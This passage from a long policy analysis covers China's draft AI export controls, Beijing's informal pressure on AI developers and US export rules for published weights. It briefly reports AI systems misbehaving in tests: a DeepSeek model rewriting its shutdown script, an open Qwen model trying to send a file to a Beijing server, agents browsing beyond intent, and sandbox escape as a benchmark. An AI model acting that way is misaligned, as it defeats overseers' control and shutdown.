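Foreigners may keep using hosted Chinese models under this scheme, whereas Washington's order to Anthropic in June restricted that kind of use. The ministry is concerned with who holds the technology. But the draft makes it easier to give weights to the whole world than to sell them to one foreign company. A private sale could take the nine weeks of the ordinary procedure, while an open release would need only the automatic licence, and the foreign company could then use the public weights without any licence from Beijing.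 Most of the burden falls on companies that want to keep their weights confidential and earn money from a few customers abroad.

The ministry has not written the rules that would determine how automatic the licence is. Its spokesperson promised that such exports could essentially go ahead as soon as the company reported them, which Global Times rendered as exports proceeding "upon registration". Colville notes that no procedure for automatic licences exists for technology. The Foreign Trade Law provides for them only for goods, where the government uses them to monitor trade. A licence to import goods usually takes ten working days. If K3 had faced the same wait and Moonshot had filed on the day the model's hosted service opened, the licence would have come three days after Moonshot actually published the weights. Moonshot could still have met its own deadline by filing a few days before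 the launch, so a delay of that length would be little more than a nuisance to developers.

However, a model published before the catalogue becomes final falls under the exclusion for public technology, so ChinaTalk's analysts expect the draft to encourage early releases of models that exceed the thresholds.

### Could a banned model publish its way out of the ban?

An item on the prohibited list cannot get an automatic licence. Akin explains that only restricted AI technology qualifies for one, so a company could not lawfully publish a model that met the malicious-code benchmarks. According to Colville, those benchmarks include a model's ability to break out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and copy itself.

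For a general-purpose model, it may be unclear which list applies. The restricted list covers finding vulnerabilities and the prohibited list covers producing adaptive malicious code, but the same model can often do both, as Epoch AI's work with GLM-5.3 and Firefox suggests. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at measured performance, actual functions, intended use and the exact wording of each entry. A developer could argue that it built a coding assistant and not a weapon, since the registration system leaves that judgement to the developer. The risk of misjudging this may partly explain why some companies weakened their models' cyber skills after the draft appeared.

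The exclusion for public technology covers every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. This raises the question of whether uploading a prohibited model without permission would itself put the model in the public domain and so exempt it from the controls.

The export rules are best read as covering the first upload of weights, which exports technology that is not yet public, but not later copying. A developer that uploaded weights without following the rules would have broken the law and Beijing could punish it, but everyone else would be free to pass the weights on. Read literally, the wording would let a developer escape the rules by publishing. The ministry excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or similar means, and does not add that this must have happened lawfully. The drafters did consider lawfulness elsewhere, since the exemption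 for important data requires that the public can obtain the data lawfully. But the literal reading would make much of the scheme pointless. The ministry would have little reason to offer a licence for open-sourcing if open-sourcing ended its authority, and the registration duty applies before an export.

A company might also try to release its weights in two steps. It could first post them on ModelScope, the Chinese site, and claim that publishing for users in China transfers nothing abroad. The weights would then be public, and it could upload them to Hugging Face under the exclusion. The ministry's explanation doesn't rule this out. Officials would probably reject the company's claim, because people abroad can download from ModelScope too. The ministry could remove most of the doubt by adding the word "lawfully" to the final text.

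### A register that could become a barrier

For now the ministry is mainly collecting information, as ChinaTalk and Colville both conclude. Officials now get advance notice of planned releases, which no export rule required before October. The registration form covers the recipient, the technology's code and secrecy grade, and the user and purpose, so the ministry should soon know a good deal about who is sending what abroad.

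Colville also thinks that the ministries have given themselves the means to delay, block or channel the best open releases later. Thorbecke reaches much the same conclusion in an opinion column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*. China has restricted exports through delay before. After it put rare earths under licence in April 2025, the ministry's slow processing of ordinary applications was enough to cripple supply abroad without a ban. The ministry could treat automatic licences the same way, drop open-sourcing from the cases that qualify for them, or move an entry from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The 2023 revision suggests that changing the catalogue takes months, but the interim registration duty shows that the ministry can impose a new requirement overnight, and the announcement lets it add further cases by notice.

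Export controls are harder to enforce on model weights than on rare earths. Customs officers can hold a shipment of magnets until the paperwork arrives, but a developer can upload its weights without filing. The licence requirement therefore works only on developers willing to wait for approval. Most large Chinese developers probably would wait, since they have staff, offices and investors in China, and the draft makes waiting a small burden.

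The lack of time for review is a bigger weakness. If clearance really is immediate, officials will learn of a dangerous model on the day it leaves. British and American testers needed one week to produce preliminary results on K3, so the ten working days usually allowed for goods would be long enough for Chinese experts to examine a model before its release. Officials would then need a reason to refuse, but the ministry has published no grounds for refusing an automatic licence. To stop the release, they would have to reclassify the model as prohibited or persuade the company to hold it back.

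## How does Beijing steer AI companies without using a written rule?

Officials who cannot refuse a release under the export rules can still ask the company to hold it back, and large Chinese companies rarely refuse in public. They listen because officials decide other things the company needs, such as whether it may list its shares, and can pressure its executives personally. Some of this leverage comes from statutes, but officials can use a statute on banking or borders to change behaviour the statute doesn't cover, and they seldom put the real request in writing.

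### A summons and a cancelled listing

The most open form of pressure is the *yuetan*, a meeting where regulators summon a company's leaders and tell them what they are doing wrong. On 2 November 2020 the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and two executives of Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled. Nine days earlier, in a speech in Shanghai, Ma had accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Ant was about to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the largest offering in history. The day after the meeting, and two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing the summons and changes in regulation.

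The regulators announced the meeting and the exchange published its reason, so those facts are not in dispute. The Wall Street Journal's report that Xi Jinping personally decided to halt the listing is based on accounts from unnamed officials.

The law explains only part of what happened to Alibaba afterwards. In April 2021 the market regulator fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) under the antimonopoly law, and Alibaba thanked the regulator. That September, about two weeks after Xi called for "common prosperity" at a party meeting, Alibaba promised to spend 100 billion yuan on the cause by 2025, though no statute required it. Officials can also signal forgiveness. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, which DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng also attended.

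Beijing's control over stock listings works best on companies that need outside money. Since March 2023, Chinese companies that want to list abroad or in Hong Kong have had to file with the securities regulator. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek grew on the profits of Liang's hedge fund, so officials could not influence it this way in its early years.

Ministries also give guidance without announcing a summons, so outsiders depend on leaks to learn about it. In September 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, relaying a Reuters report, cited three unnamed people on the commerce ministry's talks with AI companies before the export draft. The ministry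 later confirmed that it had consulted the main companies.

### Officials inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more full party members, and the Company Law requires companies to accommodate its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal job is narrower, mainly to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law.

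In April 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke-sharing app. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology the next day, promising to strengthen party work in the company and build socialist core values into its technology. The apology shows that ByteDance treated party work as part of the remedy, but it doesn't establish that the company's party committee decides anything about products. No public account describes a party committee blocking the release of a model.

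The state can also buy a very small stake with unusual rights, often called a golden share. In April 2021 a state-owned firm whose backers included a CAC fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. It chose a CAC official. In January 2023 the Financial Times found a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Company registers confirm both purchases, but nobody outside knows how the directors have used their seats. Both stakes are in businesses that carry news and video, so they are weak evidence of state control over the teams that train models, although directors can pass on what they hear.

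Officials may benefit mainly from early information, because a party secretary or a state-appointed director may hear of a planned release weeks ahead. Local governments have also made more conventional investments in AI developers. In March 2025, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, raised money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

### Passports and takeovers

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the parent company was holding their passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither DeepSeek nor the government publicly confirmed them. If The Information was right, the employer kept the passports, so staff had no government order to challenge.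 China's exit law also lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving if they decide the departure could harm national security or interests.

DeepSeek published an updated V3 model, including its weights, later that month, and an updated R1 in May. Whoever restricted the staff did not stop these releases, which suggests the worry in 2025 was about researchers taking their know-how to competitors or being questioned abroad, rather than about what strangers might do with a downloaded model.

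The Manus case is better documented. Manus, which sells an AI agent, had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The commerce ministry said in January that it would examine the deal. In April 2026 the state planning commission's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. The Business Times calls the forced unwinding the most prominent sign of Beijing's interest in controlling exports of strategic technology. The order is public, but the office did not explain its reasoning. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Beijing had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review.

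Foreign takeover review is written law, but it belongs in this section because it gives officials so much discretion. They did not have to say which technology worried them or why they could still regulate a company based in Singapore. The case is a warning to developers thinking about moving abroad to publish freely. But Beijing cannot reverse a release as it reversed the purchase, so takeover review is useful only as a threat against a developer about to upload its weights.

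### Three launches after the export draft

The ministries published the draft catalogue on 16 October 2026, and the weeks that followed are the best available test of whether Beijing steers releases informally. Three big developers, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, launched flagship models in those weeks, and all three said they had limited the models' ability to attack computer systems (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*; TechNode 2026, *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context*; Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

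| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Hy4 (Tencent) | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 24 October | 4 November | 16 November |
| Days after the draft | 8 | 19 | 31 |
| Parameters | About 3 trillion | 770 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Weights | Published by 5 November | Published 20 November | Withheld |

All three companies cut back the cybersecurity data used to train their models. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent kept material on finding and fixing flaws but dropped material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Alibaba also kept defensive data and removed data meant to improve attack skills.

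The cuts that have been measured were modest. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on its internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. It also says the filtered model, which it published openly in November, was still better at attacking software than its open predecessor from July. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

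Ding and Anderson do not report that Beijing ordered any of this. They describe a series of government signals, including a planning official's remark in early November that the country intends to build security into the development process. The companies gave safety as their reason, and Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of cyber capability.

The timing also suggests that the published draft did not cause the cyber cuts. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft appeared. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of further training, across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data, repeated training on that scale, built an unfiltered version for comparison and tested both in eight days, so it must have chosen the filtering earlier. Tencent, which had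 nineteen days, probably did too. The companies may still have known what was coming, because officials had been working on the list since the first half of the year. The dates are equally consistent with private guidance during those months and with the companies deciding on their own.

Tencent kept flaw-finding and removed attack tools, which is further evidence that companies were anticipating the rules, since the draft is also stricter on attack tools than on flaw-finding. But a security team that had never read the draft might well draw the same line. Embarrassing incidents also gave developers that want foreign customers a reason to look careful. In October Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, and researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. The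 same month, as Stan reports, the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test.

### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max

A company can decide to withhold weights on the last day, which it can't do with data filtering. Alibaba had a month to react to the draft, so the draft could have caused its decision to withhold weights.

But the draft's automatic licence and its exemption for weights already public gave Alibaba more reason to publish quickly than to hold back. Moonshot published a larger model on the same side of the two-trillion threshold eleven days before Alibaba's launch, and Tencent published Hy4 four days after it. If there was an instruction to keep flagships closed, it applied only to Alibaba.

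By April 2026 Alibaba had already kept its best model proprietary for the first time, apparently for business reasons, and in July Webster still listed its top product as closed in Transpacifica. He saw company strategy behind that earlier choice because rivals kept publishing their models, and the same reasoning applies to November. Stan's contrast between Qwen4-Max and earlier open-weight Qwen flagships makes the change look sharper than it was.

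Alibaba has a clear business reason to keep Qwen4-Max's weights private. It sells the model through its own cloud at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and other cloud companies could undercut it if they had the weights. It has promised smaller open models from the same series, though TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) notes that the press release gives no sizes, licence or date. Free small models bring developers to Qwen, while Alibaba earns its money from the paid flagship. Google does roughly the same with Gemma and Gemini.

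Still, Alibaba has more reason than most to avoid annoying officials. Its managers lived through the crackdown of 2020 and 2021, and they might keep a model closed merely because they suspect officials would prefer it. No official would have to say anything, and the managers might describe the decision as commercial. Commercial advantage seems the most likely main reason for the closed weights, though caution about the government may have made the choice easier. For the cyber cuts, concern for reputation and a sense of what regulators wanted probably both mattered. An explicit order is possible in either case, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

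Better evidence would have to come from how companies behave where the explanations predict different things:

- An instruction should change many developers at once, including some that lose by it. A start-up that depends on downloads and suddenly closes its best model would be a strong sign, especially if its competitors did the same that month.
- If Alibaba was waiting for legal clarity, it should publish Qwen4-Max once a final catalogue confirms the automatic licence. If it keeps the model closed under a permissive catalogue, the reason was probably money.
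- Dated training records would show whether each company began filtering cyber data before or after its meetings with officials. Developers rarely publish these.
- Alibaba and Tencent have public shareholders, so their financial reports might mention a government restriction on a main product.

In July Webster suggested watching for two signs of a government limit: closed-only releases from laboratories that used to publish their best models, and indications that the government required limits on open models. By late November open models carried new limits, but nobody had shown that the government required them.

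### Fast, quiet and hard to read

Informal pressure is fast. Ant's listing collapsed one day after the summons, and when British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3, four days would have been enough for Beijing to telephone Moonshot. Informal pressure is also quiet, so Beijing avoids the drawbacks of a public rule. The October draft alarmed foreign customers, but a private request to one developer might never have become known.

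A company that receives such a request has almost nothing to take to court, because a conversation is not a formal decision. Even the formal decision on Manus falls under a foreign investment law that makes security reviews final. The drawback for officials is that a company told nothing in writing has to guess what they want, and if it guesses wrong, it may publish a model they would have stopped or hold back one they would have welcomed. The day after the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian announced the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations in October, it posted that foreign internet users wanted other Chinese open models to follow, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. A developer could read that as encouragement to publish. Two weeks later, the planning official's remark about security sounded more like a request for caution.

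Foreign governments have even less evidence of whether Beijing intervened. If Beijing cited Qwen4-Max as proof that it had restrained its developers, Washington could answer that Alibaba was protecting its cloud sales, and neither side could produce a document to settle the matter. Even if Beijing had used its influence to stop the release with a phone call, it would get no credit for it abroad.

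## Why might Beijing fail, or decline, to stop its own developers?

Beijing can pressure a developer in several ways before it uploads a model, but a dangerous model could still get out. China's leaders might be content with its release, or they might want to stop it and fail. Foreigners could not tell which from the release alone. The difference matters for any bargain over releases, because a government with weak control over its companies might accept help monitoring them, while one that likes the releases would want something in return for stopping them.

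### What China gains from open releases

Beijing's most visible gain from open weights is foreign adoption. Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads for the first time in 2025, Cheung and Wang report, and developers have since made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. Countries that compete with China use these models too. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received Japanese government funding, but its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares this with Huawei's telecom exports, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells products around them and profits from the resulting dependence.

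Open release also eases China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, Cheung and Wang report. A company that keeps its weights private must run the model for every customer on its own scarce hardware. If it publishes them, foreign cloud companies supply the chips. Chinese chipmakers benefit too, because they can tune their products to a public model. Liang reckons it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In March 2025 Yoon had already described open release as a way to sidestep American sanctions, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, and she also thought Beijing might later want tighter control.

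Chinese government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a downloaded model on machines with no outside connection and adapt it using classified data. No supplier, foreign or Chinese, can then cut them off. Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights. A product director at Z.ai said in a 2025 interview that openness had made the company known and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's programming interface. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) add in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* that free models undercut the revenue of the leading American laboratories.

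A release threshold would put only some of these gains at risk. Chinese ministries and chipmakers could still get the weights under private agreements. Foreigners would probably keep building with older models, as Rakuten did for a 2026 product based on a model family that DeepSeek first published in December 2024. Beijing would mainly lose prestige and the customers who want the strongest model they can download. Those losses matter while Chinese developers lead the open field, but they are much smaller than the losses from ending open releases altogether.

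### What Xi promised in July

Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Reuters' *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order* treated the speech as his clearest statement yet of China's ambition to shape the world's AI rules, with open models as a global public good.

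The day before, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Cuba, and ten African and twelve Asian countries. China had proposed the body a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

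The text of Xi's Shanghai speech supports Webster's view that Xi's encouragement of open source came with conditions, though Homeland Security News Wire took it to be unconditional. The second of Xi's four points was that AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it so. Webster also traces the phrase about openness to a 2017 government plan, which predates today's chatbots. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that earlier in July the commerce ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with options that included barring public release. Xi could therefore have approved a ban on the next big release without contradicting his Shanghai speech.

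Officials' actions since then are better evidence of what they want. In October they proposed an automatic licence for open releases, and in late November People's Daily was still celebrating the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

The new organisation may eventually give Beijing a reason to hold some models back. In October the commerce ministry promised the organisation's members easier access to the technology exports they need for training and technology sharing, etnet reported. That privilege adds little when anybody can download a model, but it would be valuable if Beijing released a strong model only to friends, though no official has publicly described the organisation in those terms.

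### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to act against open models for helping dissidents, though many outsiders expect it to. People who want to reach a large Chinese audience, he argues, must get through identity checks and surveillance whatever software they use. He considers cyberattacks a more plausible trigger. A senior engineer at Z.ai, by contrast, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few people have the hardware to run them and the United States, which does, already has better ones. His argument applies better to hostile states than to criminals, who can rent servers and don't need the best model.

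A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Webster points out that even then, officials could order developers to remove dangerous material from the training data and let the releases continue. Chinese experts have told him that the Americans will probably encounter any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next open release. That plan relies on the danger being obvious and on Chinese models staying several months behind American ones.

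Economic conditions also matter. Singer and Sheehan found that since 2017 Beijing has tended to tighten control over AI when it felt technologically strong and loosen it when it felt behind. After DeepSeek's success in 2025, the leadership was more confident in China's technology but faced a weak economy, and Singer and Sheehan judged that this combination made Beijing's next move harder to predict.

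Some developers have begun to set limits before the government does. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The Russian business site Inc. Russia describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each kind of risk:

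- A model weaker than the best open ones can go out after routine checks.
- A model that equals or beats the best open ones but trails the best closed ones needs further assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- If a model matches the best closed systems in any of the dangerous areas, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety. Otherwise it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

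This standard rises as competing models improve. As long as Chinese models trail the American frontier, few will reach the third level, however much damage they could do, so the policy may seldom make DeepSeek withhold anything. The second level will apply more often, but there the company's own committee decides. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for downloaded weights, because the filters stay with the provider. The Bulgarian news site Actualno attributes the policy to a change of attitude among Chinese scholars and regulators over the past year, but it cites no government order.

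### Who in Beijing would decide

If officials did want to stop a release, several of them would have to agree. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the standard account of this problem, the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied Chinese energy projects, including the Three Gorges Dam. They found that below the top leadership, authority was split between ministries and provinces. A ministry and a province held the same rank, so neither could give the other a binding order. Projects moved forward by bargaining, and a determined opponent could stall one for years unless the top leaders stepped in. Political scientists call this fragmented authority.

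Later scholars have revised the account. In 2009 Andrew Mertha, also drawing on fights over dams, showed that journalists, campaigners and dissenting officials had learned to join the bargaining. Under Xi the party has moved more decisions into central commissions, several of which he chairs, so ministries have less room to ignore one another. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang writes in *High Wire* (2024) that, as a result, regulators tolerate a problem at technology companies until the leadership signals displeasure, then rush to show zeal and often go too far.

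AI policy in 2026 still shows some of the old fragmentation. Besides the split between the CAC and the commerce ministry, Homeland Security News Wire found that the planning ministry linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, which Xi's remarks on openness had not done. In July the commerce ministry led the talks on restricting models and the planning ministry also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. One ministry might welcome a release that worried another, and the eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights would leave little time to settle the disagreement. By October, however, the commerce and science ministries had agreed on a joint draft, so fragmentation had not stopped them from acting.

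Local governments have money at stake. Between 2013 and 2018 Chinese authorities created an average of 238 government venture funds a year, and Beijing later steered that system towards AI, as Singer and Sheehan describe. Local authorities have also cut the energy bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half, according to a Financial Times report that Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* summarised in November 2025. Applications for an ordinary export licence go first to a local commerce bureau, and a bureau in a city that owns part of a developer, or hopes to attract one, has an obvious reason to approve them. The ministry makes the second decision and runs the current registration platform itself, which limits the damage a lenient bureau can do.

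### What the enforcement record suggests

The handling of unregistered AI services shows how the system copes with many small offenders. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first phase of that year's campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, about a quarter as many as in the first phase of 2026. Some of the increase must reflect market growth, and the figures include offences other than failing to register. But officials found these products only after companies had released them to users. Deleting an illegal chatbot months late still does some good, but by then it would be too late to stop model weights from spreading.

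Bitcoin mining is a harder test, because the leadership clearly wanted it gone. The government ordered a crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining was zero that July but back to about a fifth by September, apparently because miners had gone underground. Officials failed to keep out an industry that needs warehouses of machines and a lot of electricity. Nobody knows exactly how much mining survived, since miners disguise their locations, but the return was too large to be the work of a few hobbyists.

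Smuggled American chips are poor evidence that Beijing's control is weak, though analysts often cite them as such. The smugglers break American law, and Beijing has had little reason to catch people who bring useful chips into the country. Chinese companies may also have obtained chips legally through subsidiaries abroad, a gap that new American guidance aims to close, according to TBS News' *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* When Beijing wanted foreign chips out of state-funded data centres, it told projects less than 30% complete to remove them or cancel the orders. Trivium noted that officials never published this guidance, so they could make exceptions later.

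Smuggling out of China is better evidence of how well Beijing can enforce its own export controls. In December 2024 China banned the sale of antimony, a metal used in ammunition and batteries, to the United States. The following July, Reuters examined trade records and found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico had jumped, apparently because traders were routing Chinese metal through those countries. China could not stop the trade even though it has customs officers to check cargoes of metal.

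### Subsidiaries, foreign sites and a lone employee

A developer could try to avoid Beijing's export rules by moving the work abroad. The rules cover only technology that leaves China, so they might not apply to a model that a Chinese group's subsidiary trained in Malaysia with staff based there. In practice, engineers in China would probably contribute code or earlier weights, and sending those abroad could need a licence. Beijing is also making such moves harder. The Jerusalem Post reported in June on rules against moving staff abroad in sensitive sectors without approval, after Manus had shifted employees to Singapore. ChinaTalk reports that the October registration duty covers a change to foreign control, so a company in Manus's position would now face the export rules as well as a takeover review.

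Beijing has little control over Hugging Face. Mainland users lost normal access to the site in 2023, but Chinese developers have kept publishing there, and the site has no duty to ask whether an uploader has a Chinese licence. To prevent a release, Beijing therefore has to stop the people who hold the weights from uploading them.

A single engineer with access to a flagship model's files could copy them in an afternoon and post them under a false name. Models have leaked elsewhere. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company had offered it only to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral blamed a leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Chinese officials evidently worry about leaks, because they raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law when they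 met with AI companies, according to Cheung and Wang. Heavy penalties would deter most employees, and developers can limit who may copy the files.

### When the leaders agree

The strongest evidence that Beijing could stop its developers is its record with large technology companies. It humbled Alibaba within months of cancelling Ant's listing, although Alibaba was far richer than Moonshot or DeepSeek is now. In August 2021 regulators limited children to about three hours of online games a week, and the big games companies applied the limit within days. None of these companies took the government to court. Once Xi or the central leadership had decided, rivalry between ministries mattered very little.

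Officials would also need to watch only a few developers. On ChinaTalk's October count, only Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba had models above the draft's size threshold, and nobody had reached its computing threshold. Adding DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent would cover most of the developers likely to cross a threshold soon, and their founders are well known to the authorities. Covering every model would be much harder. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* stresses the wide range of organisations behind China's open models, and Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading companies, of which only 3.6% came with published safety results. No ministry could examine all of those. A small laboratory could also retrain one of the large public models to make it better at hacking, using far less computing power than the original developer, and a threshold based on training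 operations might miss it.

Beijing probably has the means to stop the release of a flagship model, and the main doubt is whether its leaders would decide in time. Regulators stopped Ant Group's listing at the last moment, but they had let the company grow for years and acted only after Jack Ma publicly criticized them. A developer preparing a dangerous release would probably not give such a public warning, so the ministries would have to notice the danger themselves and persuade their superiors to act before the weights were released.

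## Which US statutes reach published weights, and what does the published-information exemption remove?

Chinese developers now have to register some releases before they upload the weights, but an American company can publish a model without telling any federal agency. If US officials wanted to stop a release, they would most likely use export controls, the power the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. But American export rules exempt information that is already public, which includes practically every open-weight model.

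### What the export rules cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS keeps a control list that gives each sensitive item a classification number. Items not on the list usually need no licence unless they are meant for a forbidden country, user or purpose.

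Under section 734.3, as BIS sets it out, the regulations apply to everything located in the United States, to American items anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products made with American technology. They therefore cover the unpublished weights of an American model. Sending technology abroad is an export, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

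The same section excludes items that other agencies regulate, such as weapons (the State Department) and nuclear technology (the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission), as well as printed books, newspapers and sheet music. It also excludes information and software that have been published, come from fundamental research, are taught in a listed university course, or appear in open patents. Anything in these groups is not "subject to the EAR", so the regulations' license requirements, blacklists and country restrictions do not apply to it.

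Section 734.7 defines "published". Unclassified technology or software counts when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations, gives five examples:

- Subscriptions that anyone may buy.
- Libraries and other collections open to the public.
- Unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that interested members of the public can attend.
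- Public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website open to the public.
- Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors, researchers or conference organisers, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

Weights on Hugging Face under an ordinary open licence fit the fourth example. The developer can charge for them, since paid subscriptions also qualify. A licence that limits commercial use but lets anyone pass copies on probably qualifies. Meta's release of its first Llama model would not have qualified, because Meta gave the files only to researchers it approved.

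The exemption is limited to unclassified information, but the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It therefore cannot classify a private company's weights just because it wants them kept secret.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also gives researchers some protection before they publish, because it excludes technology that comes from fundamental research and that they intend to publish. A university laboratory training an open model has a good claim to this exclusion. A company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets has a weaker claim, even if it plans to release the finished weights.

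### Closed weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chip exports, created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume against granting one outside a short list of allies.

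The rule applied to foreign developers too. Weights trained abroad came under American jurisdiction if the data centre ran on restricted American chips, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The rule also covered fine-tuned and compressed versions. A company headquartered in an allied country could receive controlled weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met American security guidelines.

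Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that BIS did not apply these controls to models whose weights were freely available to the public. The entry referred to the definition of "published" in section 734.7(a). BIS reasoned that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open one, since there was little point in controlling them when a stronger model was free to download. A single very large open release from any country could therefore have removed the controls on many American closed models.

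The Trump administration announced in a May 2025 press release that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and it told its officials not to enforce the text, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the press release was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Pillsbury (2026) concludes that the Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect, but Holland & Knight (2026) expects little practical change because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

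A replacement has been slow to arrive. National Law Review reports that BIS sent a draft to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that action on AI and chips was coming, and Commerce promised in its regulatory plan to issue the rule by the end of September. Meanwhile, Commerce could resume enforcing 4E091 without any public process. That would worry companies that move closed weights between countries, but it would not stop an American developer from publishing a model, because the text still excludes published weights.

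### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and the president had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A district court blocked parts of that action in March, but the federal appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk (2026). Those cases concern government purchasing, so they do not settle what a developer may publish.

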